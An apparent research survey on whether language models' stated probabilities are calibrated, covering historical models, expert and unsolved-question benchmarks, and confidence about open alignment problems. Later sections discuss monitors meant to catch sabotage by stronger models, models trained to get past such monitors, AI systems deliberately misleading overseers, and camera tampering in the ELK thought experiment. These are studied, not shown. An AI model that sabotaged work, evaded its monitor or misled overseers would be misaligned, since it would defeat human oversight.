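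The experiment would help show whether a model is calibrated to what people write or to what is true. For a modern open question, we know only the opinions. For a question from 1913 that has since been answered, we can count how many writers of the time took each side, record the probability the model gives, and compare both with the answer. Suppose that, across a few hundred such questions, an average of 75% of writers held the majority view, and that view was right 60% of the time. A model that gave the majority view 75% on average would have learned only how common it was, whereas one that gave it 60% would have learned how often the majority was right.

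For a fair test, the experimenter would have to choose questions from old books and journals without first checking which ones science has answered. Otherwise she would tend to pick famous cases in which the majority was wrong. She should also use the base model, because the theory of calibration from next-token training applies to base models, whereas nearly all the systems in forecasting contests are post-trained. She could show the model the format with a few solved questions in the style of an old encyclopedia, then sample its answers and take the share on each side as its confidence.

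Existing tests of these models measure other things. Luo and colleagues tested whether a model's knowledge stops at its cutoff. They collected 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 and measured the probability each model assigned to a short description of each event and its year. Models trained on old text assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, whereas the probabilities from Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, changed little with the year of the event. They also asked models to explain events and give the year, since a correct answer about an event after the cutoff would reveal that later information had leaked into the training data.

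*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a calibration test because it scores the probabilities that models give to possible answers. Of the models scored this way, the base version of Talkie-1930 had the best Brier score, 0.157, and a modern model with 72 billion parameters had 0.161. But the benchmark takes its right answers from texts of the period. One question is how the Indian historian Baman Das Basu would have judged Thomas Macaulay's importance for Western education in India, and the reference answer comes from his 1922 book. A model could do perfectly on such questions by reproducing the mistakes of the time. The benchmark also has 62 questions that a model should decline to answer because they depend on information nobody had yet. These test whether the model recognises the limits of its period's knowledge, but not what probability it would give to each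 possible answer.

Nobody seems to have measured yet how well calibrated these models are on questions that were open in their day and settled later. One difficulty is keeping later knowledge out of the training data. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie-1930 correctly names the US president of 1936, six years after its cutoff. Libraries add modern notes and catalogue entries when they scan old books, and instruction tuning can add modern ideas if a current model writes the examples. A model that had picked up an answer this way would appear to have predicted it.

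The models are also weak. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with mostly four options, TypewriterLM's base version scored 27.9%, hardly better than guessing, and Talkie-1930's scored 35.6%. The scores are low partly because the questions use modern wording and cover science the models have never read about. But a model that can't follow an argument about the age of the Earth may just repeat the most common opinion, and we would learn little about what a stronger model would do. There is also less old text to train on, and TypewriterLM was trained on its 54 billion tokens about 2.6 times. If the repetition made it overconfident, poor calibration might be due more to the shortage of old text than to the difficulty of open questions.

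## Tests on questions with unpublished or unknown answers

Besides asking about future events, researchers can test a model on questions whose answers come from experts and are hard to look up, or on questions that nobody has answered. The training text may not answer either kind. Researchers can measure calibration directly with the expert questions, but tests on unanswered questions have mostly measured other things, such as whether a model admits that it doesn't know.

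### Expert questions that are hard to look up

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known set of expert questions. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote its 2,500 questions. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Every question has a short answer that a program can compare with a key. Contributors could draw on unpublished research and their own experiments, and the organisers removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web.

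The exam measures stated confidence by prompting the model for an explanation, an answer, and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. Another model, o3-mini, then checks the answer against the key and records the confidence score. If the response contains no score, o3-mini records 100%, which can make a model that omits scores look more overconfident than it is.

Phan and colleagues report a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. Like ECE, it compares confidence with accuracy in each bin, but it squares the gaps before averaging them, so large gaps count for more:

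$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}.$$

The first eight models that Phan and colleagues tested answered between 2.7% and 13.4% of the questions correctly, and their calibration errors ranged from 73 to 89 points. GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy and the highest error. Phan and colleagues interpret these errors as a sign that the models make things up. Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error is not a proper measure of fabrication, because a model that invents every answer and gives each one 0% confidence would have zero calibration error.

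### Better accuracy or better self-assessment

Calibration errors on the exam have fallen a great deal since 2025, but a model's error can fall without any change in the confidence it gives its answers. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to every answer and is right 10% of the time, an error of 80 points. If its successor also gives 90% to every answer but is right 50% of the time, the error drops to 40 points, one point for each point of accuracy gained. The first model could have been perfectly calibrated despite its low accuracy if it had given every answer 10% confidence.

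We can roughly separate the two effects with published figures. The RMS error is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. Accuracy plus error is therefore an upper limit on average confidence, and equals it if the model is overconfident by the same amount in every bin. The table includes the top two models on the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page in autumn 2026. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduces the leaderboard as of May, also gives the figures for the named 2026 models.

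| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (at launch) | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| o1 (at launch) | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| Second on the leaderboard | 46.5% | 20 | 67% |
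| First on the leaderboard | 54.8% | 39 | 94% |

For most of these models, better accuracy could account for nearly all of the fall in error. If GPT-4o's error fell by one point for each point of accuracy gained, it would be 37 at the top model's accuracy. The top model's measured error is 39. Kimi K2.5 and Muse Spark have almost the same upper limit as GPT-4o, although they answer many more questions correctly.

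The second model on the leaderboard is about as accurate as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but its calibration error is 20 points instead of 51. Its average confidence can't have been above 67%. Gemini's was probably at least 72%, because no gap between confidence and accuracy can exceed 100 points, so an RMS error of 51 requires an average gap of at least 26. The second model's confidence must therefore have been closer to its accuracy overall. Of the 53 models for which Scale Labs lists a calibration error, only this one and three others have an upper limit on average confidence below 70%, and those three answer only about a fifth of the questions correctly.

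Even the second model may not know which of its answers are wrong, because the leaderboard has no measure of discrimination.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

Contributors could submit a question only if leading models had failed it. The models checked included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. All of them had to get a free-form question wrong, but one was allowed to get a multiple-choice question right. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the check and went on to human reviewers.

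Such a filter makes even a calibrated model look overconfident, just as sorting CUSP's questions by outcome would. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low accuracy at launch was partly by design. The high calibration errors were also partly by design, at least for the models in the check.

The filter probably can't explain all of the overconfidence. GPT-4o's average confidence on the exam seems to have been close to 90%. A calibrated model gets one in ten answers wrong at that confidence, so it would have to attempt about 130,000 questions to fail 13,000. Contributors made little more than half that many attempts. This calculation assumes that GPT-4o was about as confident on all 13,000 questions as on the final 2,500. Grok 2, which was not in the check, also had an error of 87 points, though it may have shared many of GPT-4o's mistakes. The filter should matter less for newer models,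 which make different mistakes.

Questions with a wrong answer key are also more likely to pass the filter, because a model that answers correctly appears to fail. If only 3% of the 70,000 submissions had a wrong key and all of them passed, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 survivors. Reviewers could remove some of these, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. After further audits, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health.

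When an exam's answer key is wrong, a confident correct answer counts as a confident mistake. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that after researchers revised flawed questions and answers, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45 to 36 points on the whole exam and from 63 to 28 on the revised questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-4.1 improved by similar amounts on the whole exam. Flaws in the exam therefore caused part of the apparent overconfidence, but most of it remained on the whole exam after the corrections.

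Questions can avoid this filter if experts contribute results they haven't published. The First Proof project does this in mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that First Proof's problems came up in the contributors' own research, and that the contributors had solved them but never posted the proofs. In the second round, expert referees graded proofs by four AI systems and gave at least one passing grade on seven of the ten problems. Ten problems are too few to measure calibration, but researchers could use the same method to collect a larger set of claims and ask models how likely each is to be true.

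### Recalling, declining and estimating

Unsolved questions have no answer key, so benchmark developers usually score something other than a probability. A model might respond to a question about Goldbach's conjecture in several ways that reflect different abilities.

- It may recall that the literature calls the question open. This is ordinary factual knowledge, and many documents state it.
- It may decline to answer. A model can learn to do this whenever a question looks difficult, without knowing whether anyone has solved it.
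- It may hold a probability that would prove calibrated, along with its probabilities for many similar conjectures, once they are settled.

A model can have any of these abilities without the others. For example, it may correctly classify a conjecture as open but give it a 95% chance of being true, when only 60% of such conjectures are true. Or it may give a good probability for a claim that it wrongly classifies as proved.

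The earliest tests on unanswerable questions, including SelfAware (Yin et al., 2023) and Known Unknown Questions (Amayuelas et al., 2023), measured whether models decline to answer. A model does well by expressing uncertainty about questions that have no definite answer, and it doesn't have to give a probability.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined Known Unknown Questions with 19 other datasets and tested 20 models. The benchmark includes questions whose answer nobody knows, as well as questions with false premises, missing details, outdated facts or no objective answer. Its main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Saying "I don't know", answering with caveats and pointing out what is missing all count as abstaining. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, labels each response as abstaining or not, and its labels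 matched human labels 88% of the time.

The models did badly on most kinds of question, and larger ones were hardly better than small ones. The exception was questions with unknown answers, where some models abstained almost every time on one dataset. This is consistent with models recalling which questions are open. Documents often mention that nobody knows the answer to a famous question, but none would mention that a particular user left out her dog's weight when asking about its medicine.

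This part of AbstentionBench measures whether a model declines to answer, and probably whether it recalls what the literature says, but not whether it is calibrated. Under the benchmark's definition, a response that a conjecture is open but 30% likely to be true would presumably count as abstaining. The same response with 70% would presumably count too, and neither score would change if the conjecture were later proved or disproved.

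### What reasoning training does to abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary post-trained models they came from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They often invented details missing from the question and gave a definite final answer, even when their reasoning had expressed uncertainty. Allowing more reasoning made answers more accurate but generally reduced abstention further.

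The Tülu 3 models have a published checkpoint after each stage of post-training, which lets researchers compare the effects of the stages. Post-training as a whole made the models abstain more on most kinds of unanswerable question. But the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, made them abstain less, as one would expect if such rewards favour guessing.

The 24% average is limited evidence about open questions because it covers all kinds of unanswerable question, including school maths problems from which the researchers had deleted necessary facts. It also comes from only two pairs of models, both from early 2025. A model may also abstain less often without having lost its sense of uncertainty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to say so in their answers.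 If so, the training mostly affects what models report, and other prompts or training might get them to express their uncertainty. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written system prompt increased abstention, though they doubt that it improves reasoning about uncertainty.

A model can recognise that it is guessing and still not be calibrated, either. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests fifteen models on several kinds of question, including some it calls unknowable, and compares their stated confidence with an answer key. On the unknowable questions, the models usually stated 25%, the test's lowest level, which stands for "I don't know". But they were right far more often than that, and these questions caused most of their miscalibration. The models had learned to express ignorance with a conventional number, which was too low for these questions. A model that answers 50% to every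 open yes-or-no question might be making the same mistake, but we couldn't tell until somebody settled the questions.

UQ, the 2025 benchmark of unsolved questions, is designed to find actual solutions, so its judge should reject the answer "Nobody knows the answer to this", which AbstentionBench would accept. UQ measures whether a model can produce an answer that survives review, which tests problem-solving rather than calibration.

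### Scoring probabilities on newly solved problems

Several newer benchmarks also consist of unsolved problems but don't rely on a language model's judgement. Solving a problem in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* means finding an object, such as a curve with certain properties, and a program checks whether a proposed object has them. These problems would be a poor source of outcomes for a calibration test. A failed search doesn't show that no such object exists, so the only settled questions would be those answered "yes", and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's probabilities would look too low. Epoch estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind.

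FrontierMath Erdős avoids this difficulty because it accepts both proofs and disproofs. Its 68 conjectures were open in August 2026, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom selected them from the problems that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures and the other models none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra resolved three more.

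Three of the five conjectures turned out to be true and two false. One of the false ones dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of $n$ numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$, and GPT-6 Astra proved that no such fraction exists. The other is about networks that are almost two-colourable. Erdős and two colleagues wrongly suspected that certain examples exist. A model that had learned only what mathematicians expected might well have been wrong about both conjectures.

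The benchmark scores proofs and doesn't ask for probabilities, but a researcher could easily add them. Before any attempt, she would ask each model how likely every conjecture is to be true, and she would score the numbers as proofs and disproofs came in. If a model had given 80% to all five of the resolved conjectures, its Brier score would be

$$\frac{3 \times 0.2^2 + 2 \times 0.8^2}{5} = 0.28,$$

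which is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. With 60% for each, the score would be 0.24.

Five outcomes are far too few to decide between these models. If 80% were the right probability, three or fewer of five independent conjectures would turn out true about 26% of the time. She would need about 36 settled conjectures, more than half of the list, to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 60% from a claimed 80% at the usual 5% significance level. She might need more, because the conjectures aren't fully independent. Seven concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which all the pairwise sums differ), and Adamczewski and Bloom note that a single insight might settle all seven, though they would find that surprising.

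She could still get probabilities for the conjectures that have already been solved by asking a model that has no web access and whose training text ends before August 2026. Nobody knew a solution to any of the 68 then, so the model can't have read one. It would be safer to use the same wording for all 68, so that her knowledge of the outcomes couldn't influence the prompts. For models trained later, Epoch AI suggests leaving out the conjectures solved before their cutoff. The main reason to record probabilities in advance is that developers retire old models, and nobody can question them after that.

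Adamczewski and Bloom mention a larger collection, OEIS Open, which would help with the sample size. It has 492 conjectures about integer sequences, also in Lean. These may be much easier on average than Bloom's selection, so good calibration on them might not carry over to his. Calibration might also not carry over within one list, because the conjectures that AI systems settle first may be true more or less often than those that stay open.

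The researcher could ask a model how likely it is to resolve each conjecture in this benchmark within its budget. These forecasts can be scored even on the conjectures that remain unsolved, since failing to resolve one is also an outcome. A forecast of 10% for each of the 68 conjectures would imply about seven successes. If that estimate were right, the model would resolve two or fewer only about 3% of the time. Such forecasts would be useful for deciding where to use computing time. But scoring them measures how well a model predicts its own performance, and a model could do this well without any idea which conjectures are true.

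Researchers could also check a model's probabilities on this list for consistency before any of the conjectures is settled. Three of the 68 conjectures concern how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians have shown that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark lists each value as a separate conjecture. A model's probabilities for the three should add up to 100%, or slightly less to leave room for the possibility that the standard axioms don't determine the answer.

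## Confidence about open alignment problems

Nobody appears to have tested whether a language model's probabilities are calibrated on broad claims about alignment, such as the claim that an agent would keep accepting correction after reflecting on its goals. Few such claims have an outcome to score against yet. Researchers have tested whether models can predict the results of alignment experiments, but the models that answered directly did little better than guessing.

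### Predicting what training will do

Training a model on data with a narrow flaw sometimes makes it misbehave much more widely. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a forecaster can predict this from the data alone. Each of its more than 5,000 questions asks how likely it is that training a given model on a given dataset will make one of 16 kinds of misbehaviour more common. To find the answers, the researchers trained the models and tested each one on 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option, asking every question 20 times. The outcome was "yes" if the model chose the misaligned options significantly more often than before training, and by a larger margin than training on harmless data produces.

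The test questions involved new datasets and models more capable than those in earlier runs. Leading language models had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5. On a set with equal numbers of each outcome, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time. Models that forecast the effects of their own training did worse than chance.

A system that added statistics to a language model's reading of the data did much better. An AI agent examined the dataset, and a model rated how strongly it encouraged the misbehaviour in question and misbehaviour in general. A logistic regression then combined these ratings with two other numbers: how often the misbehaviour had emerged in earlier runs, and how often the model already showed it. This system had an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134. About 22% of the test outcomes were "yes", so a forecaster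 who always said 22% would have scored

$$0.22 \times 0.78 \approx 0.172.$$

The system's resolution was therefore about 0.038 larger than its penalty for miscalibration. This shows that the forecasts were informative, but not how often the events it gave an 80% chance actually happened.

The probabilities came from the regression, which Chen, Lee and colleagues could fit only because they had results from many earlier training runs. The outcome they used is also only a proxy for misbehaviour. When they used the system's ratings to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset, models trained on the remaining data usually did better on the multiple-choice test, but an audit based on conversations showed little advantage over keeping all the data.

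### Why calibration might not extend

There is a simple argument against expecting a model's calibration on settled questions to extend to broad alignment claims. No loss or reward has corrected the model's probabilities for these claims, the training text contains only opinions about them, and human raters reward the answers that persuade them. Bowkis and colleagues make a related argument about research that people can't reliably judge. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that progress in AI capabilities eventually shows up in objective measures such as revenue, whereas we can evaluate alignment only by human judgement, which may be wrong.

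*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), makes the problem precise with a thought experiment. A model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program looks for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of these actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The prediction model may use information about the tampering to predict the picture, and the problem is how to get that information out of the model.

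Suppose developers train the model to answer questions about what happened, using answers from people who watch the camera feed. The model could learn to report either what its own predictions imply about the world or what a person watching the feed would believe. If people can see the truth in 900 of 1,000 cases, both strategies give the same answers and the same calibration error on those 900. In the other 100, tampering with the cameras leads people to wrongly label the result safe. A model that reports human beliefs might give "safe" a probability of 95% in all 100 cases and be wrong every time. Training on those labels would reward these wrong answers. ARC's announcement of the report describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

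The same ambiguity affects the probabilities a model gives for alignment claims. The model could be estimating how likely a claim is to be true, or how likely a well-informed researcher is to accept it. As with trivia, we can't tell which from a good record on settled questions.

Eliciting latent knowledge only works if the model has the knowledge. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models that researchers trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Simple probes of the models' activations could still recover the right answers, even on harder problems than those used to train the probes, so the models had answers they failed to report. But a model may have no answer to whether an agent would keep accepting correction after years of reflection, and then a probe could not recover one.

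Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by training for honesty from the start. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a system that approximates an honest Bayesian posterior over natural-language statements, meaning the probability that the evidence supports for each one. But it lists approximating this efficiently, with calibrated uncertainty, among the problems still open.

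This shows only that training doesn't force models to be calibrated on open alignment questions, not that they are miscalibrated. A model might still be well calibrated on them if it had learned something general about when its own conclusions can be trusted.

### A general sense of reliability

There is some evidence for such a general skill. Models trained to report their confidence on one subject became somewhat better at recognising their mistakes on others, and training on forecasts improved calibration on science questions. A person who knows when to doubt herself can apply that judgement to problems she has never seen, and a model might do the same.

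Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested calibration on open problems. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, each of which it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two sessions. The model gave each conjecture a probability of success, then worked on them for about three weeks with web access, computing tools and parallel copies of itself. Khaitan and colleagues excluded conjectures that had already been solved or had no clear true-or-false statement, which left 87.

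| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Resolved | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

By its own stated probabilities, the model should have resolved about 54 of the conjectures, but it resolved nine. It picked the conjectures itself, but that doesn't explain its overconfidence. Calibration has to hold at each probability separately, so selecting questions by a model's stated probability doesn't make a calibrated model look overconfident, whereas selecting questions that models failed does, as on Humanity's Last Exam.

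Its ranking was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. Of the 17 conjectures with a stated chance of 75% or more, 23.5% succeeded, compared with 7.1% of the rest. With only nine successes, though, a standard approximation puts the 95% interval for the AUROC at about 0.52 to 0.91. The evidence is weaker still because some conjectures were linked. For example, a single line of analysis resolved three.

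If the ranking holds up, a mathematician could use it to choose problems. She could also treat a stated 80% as about 38%, but fitting such a correction requires scored outcomes, which open alignment questions lack. A model could therefore rank alignment claims fairly well by how likely they are to be true and still give probabilities 50 points too high. These forecasts were also about the model's own success rather than which conjectures are true.

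Other results suggest that this general skill is weak or limited to some subjects. In CUSP, the large test on scientific findings, most models stated about 70% confidence in forecasts that were right half the time. *SciPredict* (2026) reports that human experts correctly predicted about 80% of the experiments they considered predictable and about 5% of those they considered unpredictable, whereas models' judgments of their own predictions didn't distinguish reliable ones from unreliable ones. In *Alignment Forecasting*, models were worse than chance at predicting the effects of their own training, which is where a general sense of one's own reliability should be most likely to help.

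In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between judging a piece of research directly and judging the process that produced it. He also describes a way to test how far a skill extends. If we can check physics problems at two levels of difficulty but not at a third, we can train a model on the first level and test it on the second, which gives us some evidence about how it would do on the third. The earlier idea of training a model on questions settled within weeks and scoring it on questions that take longer to settle works the same way. Carlsmith warns that the method fails for AI systems that deliberately mislead people about how they will behave on tasks nobody can check.

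### Questions that experiments can settle

A more cautious view is that we should rely on a model's probabilities only for questions that experiments can settle, and break larger questions down into these where possible. Carlsmith's essay is about evaluating research, not calibration, but it helps to show which questions qualify. He sorts research into three kinds. In "number-go-up" research, the goal is to improve a clear measure. In normal science, researchers judge ideas by experiments or proofs, and he thinks people have been fairly good at this. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, depends mainly on people thinking about it, and their record there is much weaker.

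Much alignment research is normal science or tries to improve a measured score, so answers to its questions can be scored. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) asks models which of two research ideas will do better on a set of benchmarks, and the correct answer comes from implementing both. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) shows that small models trained on such comparisons can match or beat leading models. In *Look Before you Leap* (2025), a reasoning model predicted benchmark scores from written descriptions of experiments with an average error of 14.6 points. The error was 9.9 points on a subset chosen partly for the model's high confidence, so its confidence seems to have been somewhat informative about its accuracy.

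Good calibration on questions like these can depend on how much comparable data a model has. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) had models estimate how well AI agents would do on cybersecurity benchmarks. For each estimate, a model saw the results and descriptions of all the other agents on the benchmark (19 in one case). The calibration errors were only 1.6 to 4.1 points, whereas predicting the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. These tests were meant to show whether models can be trusted with risk estimates that nobody can check directly, but filling in one missing result from 19 others is much easier than estimating a risk with no comparable results. *Scalable Delphi* also warns against treating its simulated experts' ranges as calibrated intervals.

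Carlsmith is more optimistic than the cautious view. He expects that AI systems doing empirical research could help us evaluate conceptual research too, for example by improving the methods people use to check AI work. This may well be right, but someone would still have to judge whether the improved methods work on questions with no known answers.

### Will an oversight method work on more capable models?

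In one method, a weaker model reads a stronger model's work and flags sabotage, such as code with a deliberate flaw. A researcher may want to know whether this method will still catch at least 80% of sabotage when the stronger model is far more capable than any model today. She can break this question into smaller ones.

| Claim: the method catches at least 80% of … | How to score it |
|---|---|
| flaws that a current model plants on instruction | Count the planted flaws it catches |
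| the same kind of flaws from a model four times larger | Repeat the test |
| flaws from a model trained to get past the monitor | Repeat the test after training |
| flaws from the developer's next model | Wait for the model and repeat the test |
| real sabotage by a far more capable model | No known method |

The experimenter can check the first four because she knows where the planted flaws are. To check the last, she would need to know how much sabotage the monitor missed. If a capable model hides a flaw so well that nobody finds it, the flaw isn't counted, and the measured catch rate will be too high.

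Suppose a model gives the first claim 90%. It gives the next three 90%, 80% and 90%, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The probability that all four hold is then

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 0.58.$$

Call this event $E$ and the final claim $W$. The probability of the final claim is

$$P(W) = P(E)\,P(W \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(W \mid \text{not } E).$$

If any of the four experiments fails, both models consider the final claim unlikely, say 5%. If all four succeed, one model might give the claim 90% and the other 30%. Before the experiments, their overall probabilities for the claim are 55% and 20%, although they agree about every experiment. Running the experiments can widen this gap, from 35 points to 60 if all four succeed. The experiments are therefore very useful for ruling out bad methods, but good results can't be used to score the most important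 number, $P(W \mid E)$, which is the probability of the final claim given that all four succeed.

That number depends on whether results on present models carry over to much more capable ones. Researchers can collect some evidence about this from smaller increases in capability. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, gives the best account so far of what such experiments can measure. Their agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and for all ten alignment failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods selected for further tests also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score for deception and human researchers closed 20%, but the agents could refine their methods over many attempts and the humans could not.

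Ten successes out of ten are encouraging but leave a lot of room for doubt. If methods carried over to larger models only 74% of the time, and the cases were independent, ten out of ten would still happen about 5% of the time. The original models were also small, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full training. This test is closer to the situation that matters, but the two models differed only slightly in capability.

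These experiments could also provide a much larger set of forecasts. The agents proposed 1,601 methods and had to describe each one in a short paper before seeing its results. A researcher could give these papers to a model with no access to the results, ask how likely each method is to close, say, a fifth of the gap, and score the answers to measure the model's calibration on short alignment experiments. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that their findings may not generalise to research that is hard to supervise, that their tests are only proxies for how models behave in use, and that agents can't work on a failure for which nobody has built a benchmark.

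Tests before release can also miss serious problems in current models. Anthropic reports, in its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved. In this case, test results did not carry over to use even at the same level of capability, and the oversight question involves a jump to a much higher level.

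A team that has just seen four experiments succeed might easily accept the 90% figure and forget that nobody has checked it against outcomes. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that handing research over to AI systems of roughly human ability could seem to go well at first and make people complacent, leaving little margin for error if the systems suddenly fail.

### Probabilities that are coherent and wrong

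Without an answer key, a researcher can still check whether a model's probabilities fit together. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, devised ten such checks. One requires the probability of a statement and that of its opposite to add up to 100%. Another requires that

$$P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B).$$

They measure a violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

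Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, violations of the conditional check above had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from news articles, so more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. But for the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that failed it more were, if anything, more accurate. They add that they tested few forecasters, and that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

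Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to bring them closer to satisfying a given consistency check. The forecasts became more consistent on that check, but their accuracy and their consistency on other checks did not reliably improve. A forecaster can also pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question.

The oversight question shows how little coherence requires. Let $A$ be the claim that the method works on the next generation of models and $B$ the claim that it works on the generation after that. Here are two sets of probabilities.

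| | Optimistic model | Pessimistic model |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 90% | 30% |
| $B$, if $A$ is true | 90% | 50% |
| $B$, if $A$ is false | 10% | 10% |
| $A$ and $B$ | 81% | 15% |
| $B$ | 82% | 22% |
| $A$ or $B$ | 91% | 37% |

Both sets are perfectly coherent. If 30% of such methods actually work on the next generation, the optimistic model's expected Brier score for claims like $A$ is

$$0.3 \times 0.1^2 + 0.7 \times 0.9^2 = 0.57,$$

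more than twice as bad as always answering 50%. No consistency check on these six numbers could reveal this.

Incoherence is more informative. If a model gives $A$ 90% and $B$ 90% if $A$ is true, but gives only 60% to both together, at least one of the three numbers must be wrong. The researcher can run a similar check by asking the model directly how likely the method is to work on far more capable models. If the direct answer is 80% but the answers to the smaller questions imply 55%, she has found an error without waiting for any outcome, though she doesn't know which number to change. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests models on this kind of relation, the law of total probability, and argues that plans to build safe systems from models' probabilities need to measure coherence.

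### Borrowing calibration from a weaker model

A second model that we already trust to be calibrated can also substitute for an answer key. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang et al., 2026) uses a weaker but better-calibrated model to correct a stronger one. In the paper's example, the two models estimate the probability that investments will double in value. The strong model gives 10% to half of them and 70% to the other half, an average of 40%. The weak model gives 50% to all of them. If the weak model is calibrated, half of the investments will double, so the strong model's average is 10 points too low. The smallest correction, measured by the Brier score, raises the strong model's probabilities to 20% and 80%.

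This correction needs no individual outcomes, but it does need the weak model to be right about the overall rate. If a share $t$ of the investments doubles, the correction lowers the strong model's Brier score by

$$0.2t - 0.09.$$

At $t = 0.5$ the correction improves the score by 0.01, no matter how the successes are divided between the two halves. At $t = 0.45$ it does not improve the score, and at $t = 0.3$ it makes the score worse by 0.03.

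Kong and colleagues corrected each post-trained model by comparing it with its base model. The table gives the calibration errors on MMLU-Redux, a revised set of exam questions.

| Model family | Base model, ECE | Post-trained model, ECE | After correction, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 |

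The correction itself used no right answers, but we only know that the base models were better calibrated because somebody scored them against right answers, as in the first column. Kong and colleagues recommend the method only where prior knowledge supports the choice of reference model or where researchers can check that choice, for instance on a small set of labelled questions. They also prove that the correction still helps if the reference model is slightly miscalibrated, as long as the two models disagree enough.

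Open alignment questions have no known answers against which to check the reference model. On these questions, a base model may well be calibrated to what writers assert. Suppose it gives 70% to each claim in a group because 70% of writers accept them, but only 40% of the claims are true. If the post-trained model gives each claim 50%, it is 10 points too high. Correcting it to match the base model would raise it to 70%, which is 30 points too high.
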